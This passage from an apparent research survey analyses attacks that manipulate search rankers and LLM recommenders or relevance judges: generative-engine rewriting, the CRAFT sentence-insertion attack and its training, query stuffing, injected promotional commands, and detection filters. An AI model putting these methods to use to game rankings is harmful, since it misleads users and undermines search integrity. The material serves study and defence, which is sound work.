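The summary produced statistically significant gains in retail and video games, and the combined styles did so in retail. No other rewriting gain was significant. In retail, the summary raised 26.2% of products in the ranking, lowered 12.8% and left 61.0% in place. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, no rewriting method produced a significant gain, and all of them lowered the average ranking of retail products.

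Appearing first in the prompt helped a page far more than any rewriting did. A website owner can't choose that position directly, but in many systems it depends on how well the page ranks in the initial search. Conventional search optimization might therefore help the travel agency more than text written for the LLM.

Puerto and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Aggarwal and colleagues to the studies' different measures, since an answer can devote more words to a page without citing it earlier. The studies also used different models and documents, so this may not be the only reason. Puerto and colleagues tested only honest improvements, so their results don't show that LLM rankers resist text written to deceive them.

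### When competitors do it too

In the same study, the average gain from rewriting shrank as more of the competing pages adopted it, and approached zero when all of them did. A list has a fixed number of places, so if every page adopts a method, the average change in rank must be about zero, however good the method is. The experiment also showed that early adopters' gains shrink steadily before adoption is complete.

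When an LLM is free to recommend nothing, competition can become a prisoner's dilemma that leaves everyone worse off. In an invented example, two travel agencies each appear in 50% of an LLM's recommendations. If one attacks, it gets 90% and the other gets 5%. If both attack, the LLM often recommends neither, and each gets 30%. Each agency does better by attacking, whether the other attacks (30% instead of 5%) or not (90% instead of 50%), but when both attack, both end up below where they started.

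Nestaas and colleagues tested attacks with four competing books on Bing and on Perplexity running Claude 3 Opus. A page's owner always gained by joining the attackers, but every book lost recommendations as attacks became more common. When several pages contained attacks, Claude often recommended none of the books. The total number of recommendations can therefore fall, unlike in a conventional ranking, where one page's loss is another's gain.

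### Rewritten pages on newer systems

*Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five rewriting methods on more recent models. The researchers invented 80 brands and published six versions of each brand's product on the public web, one original and five rewritten. The versions had the same specifications except for price, which differed by at most 0.2%. They then gave the links to ChatGPT with GPT-6, Gemini 3.6 and Grok, and asked for a ranking.

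A method called CORE came first for 76.3% of brands on ChatGPT, 66.3% on Gemini and 67.5% on Grok, compared with 16.7% expected by chance. Like Pfrommer and colleagues' tree search, CORE has an LLM revise the text after seeing how it ranks. Its last rounds used rankings from ChatGPT, feedback that the other four methods did not have. Rewriting can evidently have a large effect on current systems when the attacker can test the rewritten text on them.

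The set-up favoured the seller because the LLM also rewrote the customer reviews, which a seller normally can't edit, and because the links meant the seller's page didn't have to be found first. *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) describes a fixed pool of documents like this one as the standard way to test these methods. The order of the links still mattered. CORE's share of first places on ChatGPT was 73.8% with the links in one order and 93.8% in the opposite order.

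The experiment also revealed a problem with adding statistics, one of the best methods in the 2023 study. An automatic check compared the numbers in each rewritten description with the product's specifications and flagged all 80 descriptions produced this way. An LLM may invent figures when it is told to add them but given no source.

CORE's advantage did not extend to every model. Kong and colleagues also gave the texts directly to Claude Sonnet 5.5, which most often ranked the original first and gave CORE's version the worst average rank, 5.56 out of 6.

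## Passage-ranking attacks tried on both kinds of ranker

Few of the studies described so far tested the same edited text on both a trained ranker and an LLM ranker. A website owner usually can't tell which kind a search engine uses, so it matters whether text that works on one also works on the other.

### How CRAFT learns to write sentences

Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026), in *Led to Mislead*, built an attack called CRAFT on a trained ranker and then tested it on others, including an LLM ranker. Like IDEM and EMPRA, CRAFT adds one fluent sentence to a passage and leaves the rest unchanged. The sentence comes from an LLM that has learned from a ranker's responses to earlier sentences. The training has three stages:

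1. Collecting examples. Qwen3-32B, an open LLM, receives a query, a target passage and the five top-ranked passages, and writes candidate sentences. The program tries each sentence at different places in the passage, and a MiniLM cross-encoder ranks the results. If none reaches the top ten, Qwen3-32B revises its best attempts, for up to five rounds.
2. Fine-tuning. A second LLM learns to write the successful sentences by minimizing −log π(s | q, C, d). Here π is the probability that the LLM assigns to the sentence s, given the query q, the top-ranked passages C and the target passage d.
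3. Preference training. The second LLM writes several sentences for each passage. The researchers pair the one with the best rank inside the top ten, s⁺, with the one that comes closest to the top ten without reaching it, s⁻.

The last stage minimizes

−log σ(β · [log π(s⁺) − log π(s⁻)])

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss reacts to the difference. Suppose one sentence lifts the travel agency's passage to rank 7 and another lifts it to rank 12. In this invented example, β is 0.1 and the sentences start with log-probabilities of −30 and −28, so the LLM is more likely to write the less effective one. The loss is 0.80. If training changes the values to −26 and −36, the loss falls to 0.31.

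On the TREC 2019 queries, fine-tuning alone moved 66.0% of the passages ranked 51 to 100 into MiniLM's top ten. Preference training raised this to 79.5%.

The first-stage rules forbid sentences that answer or contain the query, but they require each sentence to include at least five key terms from the query and the top-ranked passages, or words with similar meanings. Bigdeli and colleagues call this a coherence requirement, but it also teaches the second LLM to use the query's vocabulary. For the query "learn how to fill out income tax return", CRAFT moved a passage about church employees' taxes from rank 72 to rank 4 by adding that "filling out income tax returns involves carefully reviewing each section for accuracy". The addition matches the query's words but explains almost nothing.

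In the procedure Bigdeli and colleagues published, the hidden ranker scores every candidate sentence in every position, and the attacker keeps the best version. They nevertheless write that the trained LLM needs no further access to the ranker. A website owner without that access would have to pick a sentence without scores or rely on a public ranker.

### The same passages on five rankers

The researchers made the edited passages with MiniLM as the target, then gave them to four other rankers. ELECTRA and DistilRoBERTa are cross-encoders that, like MiniLM, learned from MS MARCO. Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B is a dense retriever built on a small LLM. RankZephyr is an LLM ranker with a listwise prompt. (The researchers label it RankLLM, after the software that runs it, but it is not the DeBERTa network of that name that Liu and colleagues attacked.)

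The table gives the share of passages that reached the top ten for the 200 TREC 2019 queries. All passages started between ranks 51 and 100 on MiniLM. Brittle-BERT, Wang and colleagues' attack, adds tokens chosen using gradients. The last column divides the RankZephyr rate by the MiniLM rate, except where the rates are too low for the ratio to mean much.

| Attack | MiniLM | ELECTRA | DistilRoBERTa | Qwen3-Embedding | RankZephyr | Share kept on RankZephyr |
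|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 1.6% | 2.2% | 1.9% | 3.0% | 0.7% | – |
| PAT | 3.6% | 3.7% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 0.8% | – |
| Brittle-BERT | 42.1% | 48.3% | 36.9% | 16.8% | 3.7% | 9% |
| IDEM | 63.9% | 59.6% | 55.8% | 31.9% | 23.2% | 36% |
| EMPRA | 78.7% | 75.1% | 68.5% | 49.9% | 32.1% | 41% |
| Attack-in-the-Chain | 64.8% | 59.0% | 57.1% | 41.1% | 30.9% | 48% |
| CRAFT | 79.5% | 76.2% | 72.3% | 53.7% | 41.1% | 52% |

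The CRAFT figures are for a version built on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. A version built on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored two to five points lower on each ranker.

Every attack was weaker on RankZephyr. Brittle-BERT's top-ten rate fell by more than nine tenths, while the rates of attacks that write fluent text fell by between half and two thirds. PRADA rarely moved passages into the top ten on any ranker, but on MiniLM it raised 73.1% of passages by at least one place. On RankZephyr it raised only 23.9%, and passages dropped by 1.7 places on average.

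CRAFT barely beat EMPRA on MiniLM, the ranker it had trained on, but led it by nine points on RankZephyr. The researchers tested the effect of each training stage only on MiniLM, so it isn't clear whether the lead on RankZephyr comes from the training or from using a much larger LLM to write the sentences.

All the attacks did worse on MS MARCO's own queries, where CRAFT brought 44.5% of passages into MiniLM's top ten and 19.0% into RankZephyr's. EMPRA's rates were 43.5% and 13.5%, although its own study reported 95.6% on MiniLM. One likely reason is the choice of test queries, since CRAFT's first stage had failed to produce any example good enough for training for 125 of the 200.

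### What RankZephyr can stand in for

Bigdeli and colleagues interpret the lower rates as greater robustness in LLM-based rerankers. But they optimized the passages for MiniLM, and an attack is usually weaker against a model it wasn't optimized for. ELECTRA and DistilRoBERTa resemble MiniLM in design and training data, so the attack transfers to them more easily. The rates also fell sharply on Qwen3-Embedding, which lacks this resemblance, even though it is a trained ranker.

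Qwen3-Embedding and RankZephyr are even closer on passages from the bottom five of 1,000. CRAFT moved 56.9% of these into MiniLM's top ten, compared with 26.5% for Qwen3-Embedding and 23.5% for RankZephyr. Much of the drop therefore seems to come from differences between the models rather than from any special resistance in LLM rankers. An attacker who collected examples from RankZephyr itself might do considerably better, but the study didn't test this.

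RankZephyr's procedure may also explain part of the difference. It orders 20 passages at a time, in a window that moves up the list ten places at each step. A passage that starts at the bottom of 1,000 must finish in the top half of nearly a hundred windows to reach the first page, whereas a cross-encoder scores it once. Only MiniLM ranked the passages between 51 and 100, so the starting positions differed too.

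RankZephyr is only a partial stand-in for a general LLM, because its fine-tuning may have taught it associations between text and rank, as a cross-encoder's training does. The CRAFT experiments didn't include a general chat model without such fine-tuning.

### Position and detection

In the first stage, Qwen3-32B edited 5,000 passages from ranks 51 to 100. The new sentence worked best at the front in 63% of them, and 72.9% of those passages reached MiniLM's top ten. The rate was 54.4% when the best place was after the first sentence and 22.4% when it was after the fourth or later.

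These figures probably exaggerate the effect of position, because they include each passage only at the position where the sentence worked best. The passages listed under late positions are therefore ones where the sentence worked less well at the front, and only longer passages have late positions to try. Moving the same sentence through the same passages would be a fairer test. The researchers report no results by position for RankZephyr.

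Automatic checks barely distinguished CRAFT's passages from the originals. A classifier trained to recognize acceptable English gave both an average score of 0.8, compared with 0.7 for IDEM, 0.6 for EMPRA and Attack-in-the-Chain, and 0.2 for Brittle-BERT. Average perplexity was 42.5 for CRAFT, 45.1 for the originals, 118.4 for PRADA and 135.3 for Brittle-BERT. A term-spam detector, tested on 100 passages per attack, flagged CRAFT's passages about as often as the originals, and flagged EMPRA's and Attack-in-the-Chain's more often.

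The study reports no ratings by human readers, who might find it odd that a passage about church employees opens with advice on checking a tax return. Judging by the automatic results, replacing a cross-encoder with RankZephyr would protect best against PRADA and Brittle-BERT, which a fluency filter can already catch, and less well against attacks that such a filter misses.

### Query words and unrelated sentences

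The CRAFT experiments leave out the simplest attack, pasting the query into a passage. Tamber and Lin (2025) tested it in *Illusions of Relevance* on five dense retrievers, four trained rerankers and two LLM relevance judges, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B. An LLM relevance judge grades one passage at a time, here from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant), so it works much like a pointwise LLM ranker. Unlike RankZephyr, both judges are general models that were not further trained for ranking.

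Some of the edited passages were random passages or strings of random words that contained the full query or only its content words. Others were relevant passages with an unrelated sentence added. The researchers made five versions for each of the 97 TREC 2019 and 2020 queries. For retrievers and rerankers, the table gives the share that ranked first, as a range across models. For the judges, it gives the share that scored 3.

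| Added text | Dense retrievers | Trained rerankers | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query once, start of random passage | 0.0–6.8% | 1.9–13.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Query three times, start of random passage | 12.0–20.4% | 15.7–29.3% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Key terms three times, start of random passage | 4.9–9.1% | 13.0–19.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Query three times, start of random words | 22.7–47.8% | 20.2–39.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
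| One unrelated sentence, start of relevant passage | 2.5–9.9% | 0.0–7.2% | 53.2% | 22.6% |
| Two unrelated sentences, start of relevant passage | 0.8–3.5% | 0.0–3.1% | 55.7% | 13.2% |
| One unrelated sentence, end of relevant passage | 6.8–23.1% | 1.4–16.7% | 30.6% | 17.6% |

Repeating the query helped on every trained model, and often helped more when the rest of the text was meaningless. Tamber and Lin suggest that when a passage has no coherent subject, there is less other content to offset the query words. Both versions almost always failed against the judges.

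Unrelated sentences appear to have the opposite pattern, but the two success rates are not comparable because they measure different things. To rank first, an edited passage had to beat the original, which stayed in the collection, whereas a judge graded the edited passage alone. On the looser measure of reaching the top five, adding an unrelated sentence at the end of a passage succeeded 88% to 97% of the time on trained rerankers.

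On the judges' grading scale, a 2 means that the passage has some answer, but it may be unclear or hidden among extraneous information. GPT-4o gave a score of at least 2 to 97.9% of relevant passages with an unrelated sentence at the start. A 2 is arguably the correct grade for these passages, though Tamber and Lin treat it as a looser kind of success. Only the 3s look like mistakes, and even those passages contained the answer.

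Trained models generally penalized an unrelated sentence less when it came at the end of a passage, as Parry and colleagues found with advertisements, while GPT-4o penalized it less at the start. GPT-4o may give more weight to what comes last, which could let a relevant ending outweigh an irrelevant opening. That would also fit the finding that commands did more damage at the end of a passage. But two LLM judges are too few to establish a general rule, and Llama-3.1-8B gave its highest scores when the unrelated sentence was in the middle.

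Adding a second unrelated sentence lowered the attack's success rate on every retriever and on the rerankers where the first had worked. The rate on GPT-4o rose by 2.5 points, which is within sampling error, so the safer conclusion is that GPT-4o didn't penalize the extra text. That is still surprising, since the average MS MARCO passage has only 3.5 sentences.

Attackers can also have an LLM write the relevant passage. When GPT-4o wrote passages of about 100 words and the researchers put an unrelated sentence in front of each, trained rerankers ranked 25% to 54% of them first. The increase is partly due to the set-up, since these passages did not have to outrank an unedited original. As a judge, GPT-4o gave 98.6% of them a score of 3, but it was grading its own writing. Llama-3.1-8B gave only 0.4% of them a 3.

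All nine trained models also failed to penalize offensive content, ranking passages with a potentially hateful sentence in the top five slightly more often than passages with a random sentence of similar length. GPT-4o penalized hateful sentences, but not consistently. It gave a score of 3 to 41.4% of passages with hateful sentences and 63.1% of those with random ones.

### The cost of a cautious prompt

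An operator can instruct an LLM judge on what to look for, but not a cross-encoder. Tamber and Lin added two rules to GPT-4o's prompt. One told it to grade a passage 0 if it had harmful content irrelevant to the query, and the other told it not to give a 3 to a passage with completely unrelated content. The table averages the results over different positions and amounts of added text. Average error is the mean distance between GPT-4o's grades and those of human assessors on ordinary passages.

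| Queries and prompt | Average error | Random sentence: scored 3 | Random sentence: scored 2 or 3 | Hateful sentence: scored 3 | Hateful sentence: scored 2 or 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, standard | 0.563 | 42.5% | 96.6% | 24.0% | 76.9% |
| 2019, cautious | 0.637 | 9.8% | 89.5% | 0.9% | 16.9% |
| 2020, standard | 0.461 | 42.2% | 95.0% | 23.7% | 78.4% |
| 2020, cautious | 0.564 | 11.1% | 90.5% | 1.2% | 17.3% |

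The new rules removed most of the undeserved 3s, although most passages with a random sentence still scored at least 2, as the rules allowed. But the average error rose by 13% on the 2019 queries and 22% on the 2020 queries. Ordinary web passages often contain stray text too, so GPT-4o may have marked down good passages for it. Tamber and Lin do not identify which passages account for the extra error.

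### When query words sway an LLM

The near-zero rates for pasted queries come from passages unrelated to the query. Tamber and Lin also pasted the query into passages that GPT-4o had scored 2. GPT-4o then raised the score to 3 in 46.0% of cases and lowered it in about 6%. The same edit moved fifth-ranked passages to first place 71.1% of the time on monoT5-large and 54.6% on BGE-large, a dense retriever. GPT-4o therefore responds to query words, but mainly when the passage is already close to the subject.

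The form of the query also matters. The queries in SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, are statements rather than questions. When a claim was pasted in front of random passages, Llama-3.1-8B rated 25.3% of them 2 or higher, compared with about 1% for the ordinary web queries. monoT5-large ranked 85.2% of such passages first. Repeating a claim asserts it, which may look like an answer in a way that repeating a question does not.

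Other LLMs are easier to sway. Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, compared nine LLMs with human assessors on queries from TREC 2021 and 2022. Passages that GPT-4 wrongly labelled relevant contained 80% of the query's words on average, versus 69% for those it correctly labelled irrelevant. That difference could arise because passages near the topic are harder to judge, so the researchers also added query words to random and irrelevant passages. The added words strongly influenced the models' labels.

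This conflicts with Tamber and Lin's low rates, although they took their standard prompt from Alaofi and colleagues. The choice of models may explain part of the difference, because an attack probably succeeds more easily on a model that already calls most passages relevant. With that prompt, GPT-4o called 32% of ordinary passages relevant, close to the human figure of 33%, while GPT-4 called 53% relevant and Cohere's Command-R+ 84%.

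Both kinds of ranker can thus wrongly rate a passage as relevant because it contains the query's words. Trained rankers do this even with meaningless text, but the LLMs that Tamber and Lin tested usually do it only when the passage is on the right subject. Both kinds also still rate a relevant passage highly when it contains unrelated sentences. Synonym swaps and gradient-chosen tokens depend more on the model used to choose them, and they lose most of their effect on RankZephyr. The travel agency's page is already about passports, so adding the words "passport renewal time" could raise its rank with either kind of ranker.

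## Product-ranking attacks tried on both kinds of ranker

Bigdeli and colleagues wrote their passages for a cross-encoder and then gave them to an LLM ranker. In *GEO-BENCH*, Nimase and colleagues took text meant to influence an LLM ranker, mostly product descriptions, and also scored it with a cross-encoder.

They compared 15 methods. Ten of them have GPT-4o-mini rewrite the description in a certain style, such as a more authoritative tone. The other five add text at the end. Three of these use gradients to choose tokens (strategic text sequences, StealthRank and RAF), one uses tree search, and one prompts an LLM once for a persuasive snippet.

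### Normalized rank gain

The benchmark has 83 lists of seven to ten items from five earlier collections. Each of the 729 items takes one turn as the target, while the others in its list keep their original descriptions. Every LLM ranker receives the same prompt, which asks for the whole list in order from best to worst. The researchers repeat this with ten shuffled orders and take the target's median rank. If the model leaves the target out, it counts as one place below the last. The measure of success is

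normalized rank gain = (rank before − rank after) / (list length − 1)

In an invented example, the travel agency is one of ten passport services. Before the edit, it ranks 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 8, 9 and 9 across the ten shuffled lists, so its median rank is 8. After the edit, it ranks 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 7, and the model omits it once, which counts as rank 11. The median is now 5, so the gain is (8 − 5) / 9 = 0.33. The omission hardly affects the median, but it would have noticeably worsened the average rank.

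A gain of 1 means the target moved from last place to first. Every item takes a turn as the target, so a method that always moved it to first place would average a gain of about 0.5, and one that moved it to a random place would average about zero.

### What the attacker knew

On Llama-3.1-8B, tree search gained 0.179 on average, or about 1.6 places in a list of ten. The six strongest rewrites gained between 0.079 and 0.125, the single request gained 0.053, and the gradient methods gained at most 0.031. Strategic text sequences gained 0.013 on the only collection where the published code produced valid text.

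Tree search outperforms the best rewrite by 0.054, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.019 to 0.096. These averages give each collection equal weight. If each target counted equally instead, the Ragroll collection would supply 55% of the result, and RAF's average would rise from 0.026 to 0.097. Tree search and the best rewrite would still be ahead.

The gradient methods did worst even though they had access to the ranker's weights. They had fitted their text to prompts other than the benchmark's. RAF, for example, made the model more likely to begin a JSON list (a format for structured data) with the target's name, but the benchmark's prompt requires a plain numbered list. Text that raises the probability of one exact opening is unlikely to work when the model has to begin differently. Tree search, by contrast, tested its drafts on Llama-3.1-8B with the benchmark's own ranking prompt, using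 about 74 rankings per target. The rewrites don't depend on a particular prompt, so a change of prompt did not weaken them.

The order of the methods therefore applies to an attacker who has the weights but not the deployed prompt. This is realistic, since many companies run open models with private prompts. The order doesn't show that gradient attacks work poorly when the attacker knows the prompt.

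Tree search was also weaker here, achieving a little over a third of the possible gain, compared with between 54% and 96% in Pfrommer and colleagues' experiments. Nimase and colleagues told the attacking LLM not to address the ranker or use words such as "best" and "top", so their version is closer to a test of persuasion than of commands. None of the 15 methods is a plain command like those Qian and colleagues tested.

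### The same text under two evaluation scripts

Nimase and colleagues also scored one set of StealthRank texts with two evaluation scripts, using the same ranking model. The average gain was 0.25 with one script and 0.05 with the benchmark's common protocol. The higher figure exceeds tree search's 0.179, which supports the point about prompts, but the two figures come from different scripts and can't be compared fairly.

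An evaluation script sets the ranking prompt, the order of the products and the way ranks are combined, so this comparison can't show whether any one of them caused the fall. It does rule out the model and the wording of the attack as causes. A formatting error in the published StealthRank code is also an unlikely cause. The code wraps Llama 3.1's input in the format meant for Llama 2, but when the researchers corrected this and generated new texts, the average gain was even lower, at 0.031.

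StealthRank almost always succeeded when Tang and colleagues tested it but mostly failed when Xing and colleagues did. In GEO-BENCH, its gain on the product collection that both studies used is only 0.03 or 0.04. RAF's gain there is 0.02, whereas the ranks published in its own study imply a gain of about 0.20. Rivalry is unlikely to explain the low scores, because Xiyang Hu co-authored all three studies.

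The choice of targets can matter as much as the script. An earlier version of GEO-BENCH tested each rewrite on only the first item in each category. On a collection with six categories, the authoritative style gained 0.83, the highest score there, and the researchers presented it as strong promotion that escaped their simple detectors. When they used all 60 items in the collection as targets, the same style gained 0.09. They had also changed the protocol and may have used a milder version of the style, so the number of targets doesn't explain the whole drop, but six targets were too few to support the original claim.

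### Four LLM rankers and a cross-encoder

The table gives the average gain for the ten rewrites on each ranker. The cross-encoder is from the BGE family of open models, and shuffling the list does not affect it.

| Rewrite | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Mistral-7B | GPT-4o-mini | BGE cross-encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several styles combined | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Quotations added | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.10 |
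| Citations added | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Statistics added | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.03 |
| Authoritative tone | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Summary for LLMs at the front | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| Technical terms | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.04 |
| Unusual words | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| More fluent wording | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
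| Simpler language | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

The methods that work best on one LLM ranker tend to work best on the others. Nimase and colleagues ordered the methods by gain for each ranker. The rank correlation between any two LLM rankers was 0.84 to 0.94, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, but between the LLM rankers and the cross-encoder it was only 0.17 to 0.59. With so few methods, a correlation below about 0.5 could easily be due to chance. For the ten rewrites alone, the rounded figures in the table give a correlation of about 0.9 between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, and about zero between Llama-3.1-8B and the cross-encoder.

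Added quotations show the clearest difference between the two kinds of ranker, gaining 0.105 on Llama-3.1-8B and losing 0.103 on the cross-encoder. By contrast, StealthRank's text barely affects the LLM it was written for but does better on the cross-encoder, which it was not designed to attack. The summary written for LLMs also gains far more on the cross-encoder than on any LLM.

Text built for an LLM ranker can also change a trained ranker's rankings, but success on one LLM predicts success on another LLM much better than on this cross-encoder. The comparison includes only one cross-encoder, and another might respond differently. In the CRAFT experiments, even cross-encoders with similar training differed by several percentage points on the same passages.

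Six of the ten rewrites raised products' rank with every LLM ranker, whereas Puerto and colleagues had found such rewriting largely ineffective. But the measured gains differ less than this suggests. On GPT-4o-mini, the six rewrites gained between half and three quarters of a place in a list of ten, and Puerto and colleagues' best rewrite gained just over a third of a place. Puerto and colleagues also measured the order of citations in an answer, while the GEO-BENCH prompt requires a complete ranking and includes a warning that the user will probably choose the first product.

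### Why the rankers disagree

Fluency is a poor explanation for why StealthRank's garbled text does better on the cross-encoder and the readable quotations do better on the LLMs. Rewriting a description only to make it more fluent gained 0.01 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.03 on the cross-encoder.

The gains do not seem to come from a bias toward LLM-written text. If models ranked their own writing higher, GPT-4o-mini should have shown the largest gains, because it wrote the rewrites, but its gains were generally the smallest. When Qwen2.5-14B wrote the summaries instead, they lost 0.027 in its own ranking. A general bias toward LLM-written text would also have helped the four ineffective styles.

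The position of the added text could explain some of the results, since the summary comes at the start of the description and earlier studies found that trained rankers respond most to opening words. But StealthRank's text comes at the end, so position can't explain both. Omissions also contribute, because Llama-3.1-8B left the target out of 6.3% of its lists when the description had a summary, compared with 3.6% for unedited lists, and a cross-encoder can't leave anything out. That difference is probably too small to explain a gap of 0.21.

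Query words are a more promising explanation for the cross-encoder's behaviour. The one published set of examples is for a blender. StealthRank's addition uses the word "blender" twice and ends with a request to "promote this blender at the top of recommendation". The cross-encoder may score the text higher for the repeated word, as trained rankers did in the experiments with pasted queries. A quotation from a satisfied customer would mostly add other words. RAF's addition to the same description doesn't contain "blender" and names a competing product. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single example, but the published code includes the edited texts and ranks for every target, so anyone could check whether the cross-encoder's gains increase with the number of query words.

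The two kinds of ranker also had different tasks. The prompt told the LLMs to recommend the best products, and a quotation, a citation or a statistic can look like a reason to prefer one. All three improved rankings on every LLM, but none did on the cross-encoder, which only estimates how well a description matches a query. Every item in a list of blenders matches a request for a blender, so small differences in wording could decide the cross-encoder's order. In one collection the query names only a kind of document, such as "web page" or "news article", so relevance to it means very little.

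This difference in task may explain much of the disagreement, and GEO-BENCH cannot separate it from the difference between models. A fairer test would use specific queries and prompt the LLMs to judge only relevance. Until then, the low correlations are better evidence of a difference between recommending products with an LLM and matching them with a cross-encoder than of a difference between the two kinds of model.

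### Rewritten pages in a complete search system

In *SAGEO Arena*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used more realistic queries and combined both kinds of model in one system. BM25 searches 171,003 web pages, a cross-encoder reranks the best passages, and an LLM answers from the top ones with citations. For each of 2,700 queries, the researchers picked a page that had reached the LLM, rewrote it without using the query, put it back in the collection and ran the search again.

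The survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) reports that rewriting only the main text lowered the pages' presence in the top 20 retrieved results by about 9%, their presence in the top ten after reranking by 16%, and their citations by 6%. Pages evidently dropped out during cross-encoder reranking as well as BM25 retrieval.

The harm is probably smaller than these losses suggest. Every chosen page had already reached the final stage, so no rewrite could bring a page into the results, and even a neutral paraphrase would have pushed some out. Pages that start lower might gain, as the average target did with several rewrites on GEO-BENCH's cross-encoder. Kim and colleagues also found that improving titles, headings and other structural information reduced the losses in retrieval.

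### How much promotion survives a filter

Nimase and colleagues measured how easily three automatic checks could spot the edits. One compares the perplexity of the edited description with that of the original. StealthRank's text raised perplexity by a factor of 3 to 5.5, depending on the collection, and strategic text sequences raised it by a factor of 9. Most rewrites lowered it, so a perplexity limit would not catch them. The check also needs the original description, which a search engine may not have.

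The keyword check looks for 24 words and 54 phrases, such as "best" and "must recommend". It flagged 74% of the descriptions that combined several styles and 31% of those written in an authoritative tone. It flagged 5.6% of unedited descriptions on average, but 20% of those in the collection that includes news and web pages, where words like "first" and "leading" are common.

For the remaining check, an LLM judge reads a description and estimates the probability that it is manipulative. The judge scored a random edited description higher than a random original 98% of the time for added quotations, 96% for statistics and 93% for citations, but only 83% for the summary and 72% for the authoritative tone. Guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o-mini presumably invented many of the quotations and statistics, which may be why the judge found those edits easier to detect.

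The table shows the average gain on Llama-3.1-8B that remains after filtering. At the chosen threshold, the judge alone flags about 6% of unedited descriptions. The combined filter blocks anything that either the judge or the keyword check flags, which includes about 10% of unedited descriptions.

| Method | No filter | Judge | Judge and keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, text by Llama-3.1-8B | 0.179 | 0.074 | 0.054 |
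| Tree search, text by Qwen2.5-14B | 0.177 | 0.136 | 0.081 |
| Several styles combined | 0.125 | 0.108 | 0.015 |
| Quotations added | 0.105 | 0.020 | 0.007 |
| Authoritative tone | 0.083 | 0.078 | 0.043 |
| Summary for LLMs at the front | 0.079 | 0.075 | 0.046 |
| Single request for a snippet | 0.053 | 0.046 | 0.030 |

The judge removes most of the gain from quotations, which the cross-encoder penalizes. It removes little of the gain from the combined styles, the authoritative tone or the summary. These are also the edits that gained on both kinds of ranker, so an attacker who doesn't know which kind a search engine uses would choose them. The keyword check stops most of the combined-style rewrites, but an attacker who knew the keywords could avoid them.

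Tree search promotes products equally well whether Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen2.5-14B writes the text, but the judge removes more than half of the gain with Llama and less than a quarter with Qwen. An attack's detectability can therefore depend as much on the model as on the method.

The judge's threshold is also hard to set. When the researchers chose it to flag at most 5% of originals on average, it flagged none in Ragroll and 17% in the collection of strategic text sequences. When they chose it using only the other four collections, it flagged 43% of the originals in the strategic text sequences collection. A shop that set its filter using one kind of product could block many honest sellers of another.

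No people rated the edited descriptions, so it isn't known whether shoppers would notice the manipulation or be misled by the claims. Tree search added to the blender's description that "a decade of culinary expertise" stood behind the product, which the original doesn't mention, and none of the three checks tests whether such claims are true.

### Larger and newer rankers

All of GEO-BENCH's LLM rankers date from 2024 or earlier, and the three open ones have between 7 and 14 billion parameters. Rewriting generally produced the smallest gains on GPT-4o-mini, but one commercial model is too little evidence that better rankers resist it. Before the CORE method won most first places on ChatGPT with GPT-6, its developers at the University of Illinois tested it on larger models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5, Claude 4 and Grok 3), with 200 products in each of 15 categories.

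Those experiments tested LLMs, so they don't show how well CORE's text would work on a trained ranker. The lists in GEO-BENCH are also in English and have at most ten items. A cross-encoder in a search engine usually ranks a hundred or more candidates, many of them irrelevant, so words that match the query would probably matter more there than among ten products of the same kind.

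## Detecting manipulated text and training rankers to resist it

A search engine can try to detect and remove manipulated documents before ranking the rest, or train its ranker so that edits have less effect. Detection is simpler to add because the ranker doesn't change.

### Detectors for trained rankers

In *Defense of Adversarial Ranking Attack in Text Retrieval*, Chen, He and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark for detecting attacks on trained rankers. They used PRADA, PAT and IDEM to edit MS MARCO passages that MiniLM had ranked between 51 and 1,000, and kept only the edited passages that rose in the ranking. This left about 144,000 examples for training detectors and 10,065 for testing them. Each edited passage is paired with its original, so random guessing would be right half the time.

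Three of the detectors need examples of attacks only to set a threshold: the term-spam detector from earlier studies, a detector that measures perplexity with GPT-2, and a classifier trained to recognize grammatical English. The researchers also fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa to tell edited passages from originals. The table gives the accuracy of four detectors on each attack.

| Detector | PRADA | PAT | IDEM |
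|---|---|---|---|
| Term spam | 48.9% | 58.3% | 69.8% |
| Perplexity | 74.5% | 59.7% | 50.8% |
| Grammar | 80.9% | 80.3% | 58.7% |
| RoBERTa, trained on all three attacks | 99.0% | 99.2% | 96.1% |

Perplexity measures only how predictable the wording is. A language model wrote IDEM's sentences, so GPT-2 also gives them a high probability. At the chosen threshold, the perplexity filter flagged 27.6% of the passages IDEM altered and 26.1% of the originals. A stricter threshold would catch more attacks but also flag more originals. The term-spam detector did best on IDEM, which repeats query words, and no better than guessing on PRADA, which mostly doesn't.

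RoBERTa's high accuracy depends on training it on the same attack. The next table shows the share of edited passages it flagged after training on different attacks, with the grammar detector for comparison.

| Detector | PRADA | PAT | IDEM | Originals wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on PRADA | 99.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| RoBERTa, trained on PAT | 11.6% | 99.9% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
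| RoBERTa, trained on IDEM | 2.2% | 11.7% | 96.1% | 2.6% |
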